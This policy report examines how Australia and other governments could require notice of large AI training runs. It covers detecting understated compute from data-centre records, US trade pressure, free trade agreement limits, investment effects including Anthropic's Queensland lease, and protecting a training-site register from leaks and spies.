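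Overstatement is easier to detect. If the same developer reported a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP on that cluster, the chips would have needed 92% utilisation, far above what engineers achieve. Officials could conclude that the developer had probably used a second site and ask where it was. Infrastructure data can therefore show much more convincingly that a site was too small for the declared run than that the run was larger than declared. This limits its use, because a developer that wants to avoid attention will understate the size of its run.

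To detect whether a developer had understated a training run, officials would need the provider's records of which chips worked together and when, as well as total usage. A developer might explain away a large bill, but it would find it harder to explain why 40,000 chips had exchanged data in sync for 80 days if its declared run needed them for only eight.

Infrastructure data is most valuable for finding developers that haven't reported at all, because officials don't need to estimate anything precisely. They can take the list of customers with very large clusters and remove those that have sent a notice. Most of the remaining companies will be using their clusters for innocent purposes, such as running finished models or recommending videos. Few customers can rent 40,000 linked chips, so officials could contact each of them. The Commission could use this list to find models that developers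 had failed to report, and Australia's new regulator could use it to decide whom to inspect.

Officials could also use developers' notices to check the register. If a developer names a site that isn't on the register, either the developer has made a mistake or the operator has failed to register. Each source would then help officials enforce the other, provided that both used the same name for the site and the same company number for the developer. Officials can't currently match the EU's two sources this way, because its notice omits the site and its energy report omits the tenant.

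Australia is well placed to make this connection because it is writing rules for data centres and AI developers in the same legislation. It could require developers to give notice when they commit computing power to a large training run, stating the site, planned compute and dates. Operators of sites above 30 MW would separately name their largest tenants, and cloud providers their largest customers. PM&C also recommends encouraging frontier companies to do research and training in Australia, to give the government more leverage over them. A developer with staff and a billion-dollar cluster in Sydney has more to lose by ignoring a regulator than one that only sells subscriptions there online.

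## What would disclosure cost in diplomacy, investment and security?

A host country that asks for details of a training run may annoy the United States, where most frontier developers are based, or lose data centres to a country that asks for less. The records it collects would also be a target for spies. American pressure over foreign technology rules is well documented, as are breaches of government databases. There is much less evidence that reporting requirements drive data centres away.

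### Washington and its AI companies

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Leading developers had voluntarily let the institute test models before release. An American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

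The White House soon dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October, which The Straits Times relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The dispute was about models rather than computing. The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. That reason hardly applies to a notice that a developer has reserved 40,000 chips in Sydney, because nobody can use the notice for hacking. But the official's other reason, that the companies are American, would apply equally to a demand for facts about their training runs.

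The US government would find it awkward to object in principle to such disclosure. Its export control agency, BIS, proposed in 2024 to collect much the same information from American developers, and its November 2026 rule requires overseas data centres to investigate their customers. No American official appears to have publicly opposed or endorsed an ally's plans to collect data on computing.

### Taxes, fines and tariffs

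The United States has pushed much harder against foreign rules that cost its technology companies money. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, a tax on large technology companies' revenue, and Canada withdrew the tax within days. That August, Trump threatened to raise tariffs and limit exports of American chips to countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. For a country that wants AI data centres, the export limits could be worse than the tariffs.

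The pressure continued in 2026. In *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, Kirkwood (2026) reports a threat of 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. Talks on a UK-US technology agreement had restarted but remained stuck on Britain's digital tax and online safety rules. Britain has a lot to lose, because American companies promised £31 billion of investment, mostly in AI infrastructure, when the governments first announced the agreement.

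Australia has had warnings too. In August, some US Republicans called for retaliation over its new charges on large technology companies (Gao, 2026, *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges*). In September, the White House objected to a draft Australian law on social media algorithms and grouped its penalties with digital services taxes (Stan, 2026, *White House warns Australia over social media algorithm rules carrying A$109M fines*). Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, replied that Washington hadn't contacted her ministry about the bill, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

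A duty to report training runs takes no revenue from anyone and doesn't restrict what a company may publish, so it should attract less anger than any of these measures. The penalty for not reporting is more likely to cause conflict. The US government would see a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, as similar to the fines it already complains about. It would not see the SOCI Act's fines of tens of thousands of dollars that way, but they are too small to deter a frontier developer. Australia might avoid some of this conflict by penalising companies that don't report in other ways, such as slowing their approvals.

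A security purpose may not protect a rule from American complaints. The US Trade Representative's annual list of foreign trade barriers ran to 534 pages in March 2026. The Canadian Shield Institute's *Canadian sovereignty is an American trade irritant* (2026) argues that the United States treats even Canada's efforts to protect government data as discrimination against American companies.

The United States now takes longer to carry out tariff threats. The Queenslander's *Trump unveils proposed tariffs on 14 trade partners* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ruled earlier in the year that Trump had unlawfully used emergency powers to impose tariffs on about 60 countries. The administration has since turned to other laws. Its November proposal for new tariffs on 14 trading partners needs public hearings and is unlikely to take effect before 25 January 2027. The proposal concerns industrial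 overcapacity and doesn't directly affect Australia. But Trade Representative Jamieson Greer still describes tariffs and limits on market access as the way to enforce trade commitments (Furman, *Jamieson Greer at the IOP Forum*, 2026).

Fear of an American reaction may already influence British policy. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that, days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats told Trump officials that he wouldn't target American technology firms. His government now wants international agreement on AI safeguards before introducing a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common standards. The government may want to avoid a dispute with Washington, but it might also reasonably prefer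 common rules because developers can train in many countries.

### What trade agreements allow

Australia would have a good legal defence under its free trade agreement with the United States, in force since 2005. The agreement lets each country take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, which leaves most of the judgement to that country. The investment chapter also lets a government require investors from the other country to supply information about their investments solely for informational or statistical purposes, if it protects confidential business information. An American company can't take Australia to an investment tribunal, because the agreement didn't create one.

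A government that used the reports to enforce safety rules could no longer call their purpose solely informational. It would have to rely on the security exception or show that it treats Australian and American companies alike. A compute threshold would formally apply to every company, but nearly all the companies above it would be American, and the United States has called digital taxes discriminatory for the same reason.

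Newer American agreements may be more restrictive. *New analysis shows the UK-US Digital Trade Agreement puts Big Tech regulation*, by the Australian campaign group AFTINET, summarises a report by the Trade Justice Movement, a British coalition. The report warns that American clauses protecting source code and algorithms make it harder for regulators to demand audits or information about how AI systems work. It predicts similar problems for Britain under a digital trade agreement it is still negotiating with the United States.

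These clauses shouldn't prevent a government from asking for a run's location, dates and number of chips, because none of these facts is source code or an algorithm. They would matter more if an inspector wanted to read a developer's training code to check its declared compute. A broad clause protecting commercial secrets would be a bigger problem, because a developer could argue that its training schedule is a commercial secret.

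Even a strong legal position has limited value. The 2005 agreement didn't stop the United States from imposing a 10% tariff on most Australian goods in April 2025.

### Sharing with allies

Australia might reduce American objections by offering to share what it collects. The two countries already exchange intelligence with the UK, Canada and New Zealand through the Five Eyes partnership. Australian officials could send Washington a notice about a training run in Queensland on the day they received it. The US government would get information it doesn't routinely collect now, and would have less reason to suspect that an ally was learning about American companies without telling it.

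The same arrangement could reveal one ally's secrets to another. Suppose a British developer planned to train its next model in Canada, and Canada passed the notice to Washington. American officials would learn when a competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic expected to finish its model. Intelligence partners normally need the originating country's consent before they pass information on, but that rule doesn't stop the receiving officials from drawing their own conclusions. Allies could limit the problem by routinely sharing only each run's country, approximate size and quarter, and releasing the company's name if a specific concern arose.

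AI safety institutes need different information because their main job is to test models. It helps them to know that a large model is coming and roughly when, but they have little use for the data centre's address. They also depend on developers' goodwill, which they could lose by handling reports that developers resent. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also has a conflicting duty, because the Commerce Department told it in 2025 to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

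### Anthropic's plan for Australia

The best evidence on investment comes from Anthropic's plan to buy 1.4 GW of data centre capacity in Australia, because official papers show what the company asked for. 赵's *Anthropic 斥资150亿美元赴澳“圈地” 1.4GW 算力，AI基建军备赛逃离美国本土瓶颈* relays an Australian Financial Review report on a confidential tender in which Anthropic sought at least 1 GW in operation by the end of 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, in April 2026. Amodei had requested the meeting to discuss barriers to AI training, particularly copyright, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026).

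According to Treasury notes reported by Gilbert + Tobin, Anthropic's investment in developing models and in the data centres they need was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". The company wanted to know what it might owe rights holders, and argued that there were too many small rights holders to arrange a licence with each. AI companies proposed paying into a fund for musicians and artists in return for an exemption, but rights holders rejected the proposal. None of the reported requests was for less disclosure.

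In September, Anthropic signed its first long-term Australian lease, for a campus west of Brisbane. The Singaporean developer Zerra DC is building the campus at a cost of about A$30 billion (The Queenslander's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026)). It has a planned capacity of 2.16 GW and should open in phases from 2027, according to 李's *边喊“AI放缓”边扩张算力？*, a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting. The campus still needed foreign investment approval. People familiar with the deal told Reuters that Anthropic would use the site mainly for inference, not training.

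Anthropic signed two months after the government announced mandatory standards for large data centres and AI training, so the prospect of new rules evidently didn't deter it. The planned use also fits the view that copyright is the main obstacle to training. That same week, an OpenAI executive warned that the company couldn't invest in Australian training centres under the current copyright rules. But this is only one deal, and the two sides may have negotiated most of it before the July announcement.

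The site's use could also change from inference to training. If Zerra DC filled the whole campus with Rubin chips, the site could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the likely size of today's largest, in less than two weeks, even after allowing for the power used by cooling. Treasury could make its approval conditional on notice of any switch to large-scale training, which would require nothing of Anthropic while it used the site for inference.

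### Would reporting drive investment away?

The paperwork itself is cheap. At US$200 an hour, the reports in BIS's 2024 proposal would have cost each developer about US$66,000 a year, compared with a US$15 billion investment.

Delay is much more expensive. If a company has already spent US$15 billion on a site and could earn 8% a year on that money elsewhere, each month the site stands idle costs it about US$100 million. A developer therefore has good reason to resist a rule that makes it wait for permission before training, but little reason to resist one that only requires a notice. Governments that want early knowledge can get it from a notice alone.

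Predictions that Australia will lose investment mostly concern obstacles other than disclosure. An article in The Strategist names Canada and Japan as alternatives to Australia for training, and points to Japan's favourable AI laws and nuclear power. It adds that early American court rulings have favoured AI developers on copyright. Its author, who runs Good Ancestors, was arguing for the training permit described earlier.

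Matt Kean, who chairs Australia's Climate Change Authority, said in October that Australia was competing with the Middle East and Europe and that its regulations could deter companies. But in The Queenslander's *Australia should ‘roll out red carpet’ for data centres* (2026), he also calls for faster approvals and clear rules on water and renewable energy. Mansour, Thomas and colleagues at the law firm Clayton Utz predict in *From Principles to Power Points* (2026) more cautious investment and delayed decisions, because developers would have to underwrite new power supplies and pay the full cost of grid connections.

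Developers also face obstacles in rival locations. In Virginia, the data centre company QTS abandoned a huge project after opposition from residents and lawsuits, according to 赵. A developer that has found land, power and a willing local government in Queensland is unlikely to give them up just to avoid a disclosure requirement.

Research on investment screening is only indirectly relevant. *The Determinants of Foreign Direct Investment* (Mistura and Roulet, 2019), an OECD working paper, estimated that cutting a country's restrictions by 10%, as measured by an OECD index, could raise its stock of foreign investment by about 2.1% on average. The index combines screening with limits on foreign ownership, staff and operations, which are far more burdensome than reporting. The estimate also covers whole economies, whereas data centres depend unusually heavily on electricity. No published study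 seems to examine how a reporting duty alone affects data centre investment.

Companies still gain from saying they might leave. Professor Walsh of the University of New South Wales, quoted by The Queenslander, thinks data centre investments have given AI companies leverage over copyright law. Walsh calls Australia "a cheap place to lobby for change" because its technology laws set precedents for other countries. A developer might therefore oppose an Australian reporting duty, even one that costs it little, so that larger countries don't copy it.

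### Queensland and the Northern Territory

Competition for data centres also divides governments within Australia. At a meeting of energy ministers on 28 July 2026, Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed most of the proposed national energy rules, and even the idea of a national rulebook. The plan needed the support of every state and territory, so either government could block it (Stan, *Queensland and NT reject Australia's data centre energy rules*, 2026). Seven weeks later, Queensland's premier, David Crisafulli, announced the Anthropic deal (Dunya News, *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says*, 2026).

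The August agreement between federal and state leaders didn't settle what the national standards should contain. The September consultation included a promise to preserve the states' authority.

The two governments objected to energy rules, not to disclosure. A reporting duty would be easier than energy rules to introduce without their support, because the SOCI Act rests on federal powers, such as the power to regulate corporations, so Parliament can extend it without the states' consent. But states handle planning applications and hold useful records about land and electricity. If Queensland refused to share these records, federal officials would find it harder to check what an operator told them.

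### A list worth stealing

A list of training sites with their capacities, tenants and dates would help a spy decide which building to target and when. The model is usually the most valuable thing in a training centre, and a thief gains most by stealing it near the end of the run, when the developer has paid for nearly all the training.

Hackers have already broken into similar government systems. In December 2024, the US Treasury disclosed an intrusion that it blamed on China, and CNN reported the following month that the hackers had reached the office that reviews foreign investments for CFIUS. Earlier in 2024, intruders got into the system that CISA, the US cyber security agency, used to collect chemical plants' security plans, though CISA found no evidence that they took data. Neither case involved AI, but both systems held the kind of information a register of training sites would contain,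 and both belonged to agencies with a security role.

The extra harm from a leak depends on what outsiders can already find. Satellite images and permits reveal the location and approximate power of most of the largest sites, so a spy would gain little from seeing those details in a leaked register. Tenants' names, chip counts, training dates and the addresses of smaller sites are harder to find. Leaving them out would reduce the risk, but they are also the facts that make a register most useful to the government.

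Officials can make the list less useful to a thief. A notice could give the month a run will start instead of the day. Officials could store tenants' names separately from addresses, and delete the details of a run once they no longer need them. They also don't need descriptions of a site's guards, locks or network defences to know that a run is planned.

Information can also get out without hacking. Treasury's notes on Anthropic became public under freedom of information law three months after the meeting, and a newspaper obtained the company's confidential tender. Exemptions for national security and trade secrets would probably protect an entry in a register. But officials also write briefings and emails about what they learn, and a developer can reasonably worry that some of these will become public.

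### Who may see the data

Under the SOCI Act, anyone who discloses protected information without authority can go to prison for up to two years. Protected information includes confidential commercial information and facts whose release could harm national security or an asset's security. A tenant's name and chip count would probably qualify as protected information.

The Act has exceptions for sharing within government. The Secretary of Home Affairs can give protected information to ministers responsible for certain subjects, such as national security, defence, foreign investment and industry policy, and to their departments, to help them do their jobs. Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department, so the Secretary could probably give it the register entries it needed for its work. The institute couldn't then pass them to a university or an outside testing company without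 another legal ground.

Similar rules elsewhere also leave room for sharing, though each has its own conditions.

| Information | Held by | Sharing with an AI safety body at home | Sharing with a foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian asset register | Home Affairs | Probably allowed through the industry department | No general permission, but possible if the company consents |
| Australian investment filings | Treasury | Allowed only for purposes listed in the law | Possible on national security grounds |
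| CFIUS filings | US Treasury | Allowed where national security requires it | Allowed for allies and partners on the same test |
| EU notices of large models | European Commission's AI Office | The AI Office is itself the regulator | Only with regulators covered by a confidentiality arrangement |

Australia has a stricter rule for reports of cyber incidents. Since 2024, the Australian Signals Directorate has had to limit how it uses and shares information that companies volunteer about an incident. If a developer told the agency that someone was stealing a model, the agency could involve other officials in the response, but it generally couldn't give a regulator the details to help prove the developer broke the law or to fill gaps in a list of training runs.

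Parliament adopted this limit so that companies would ask for help quickly, without fearing that they were supplying evidence against themselves. Removing it to improve visibility into training runs could leave the government knowing less about attacks on AI developers. A separate duty to notify the government of training runs would avoid this conflict, provided the law named the AI Safety Institute as a recipient and stated what the Institute could do with each notice.
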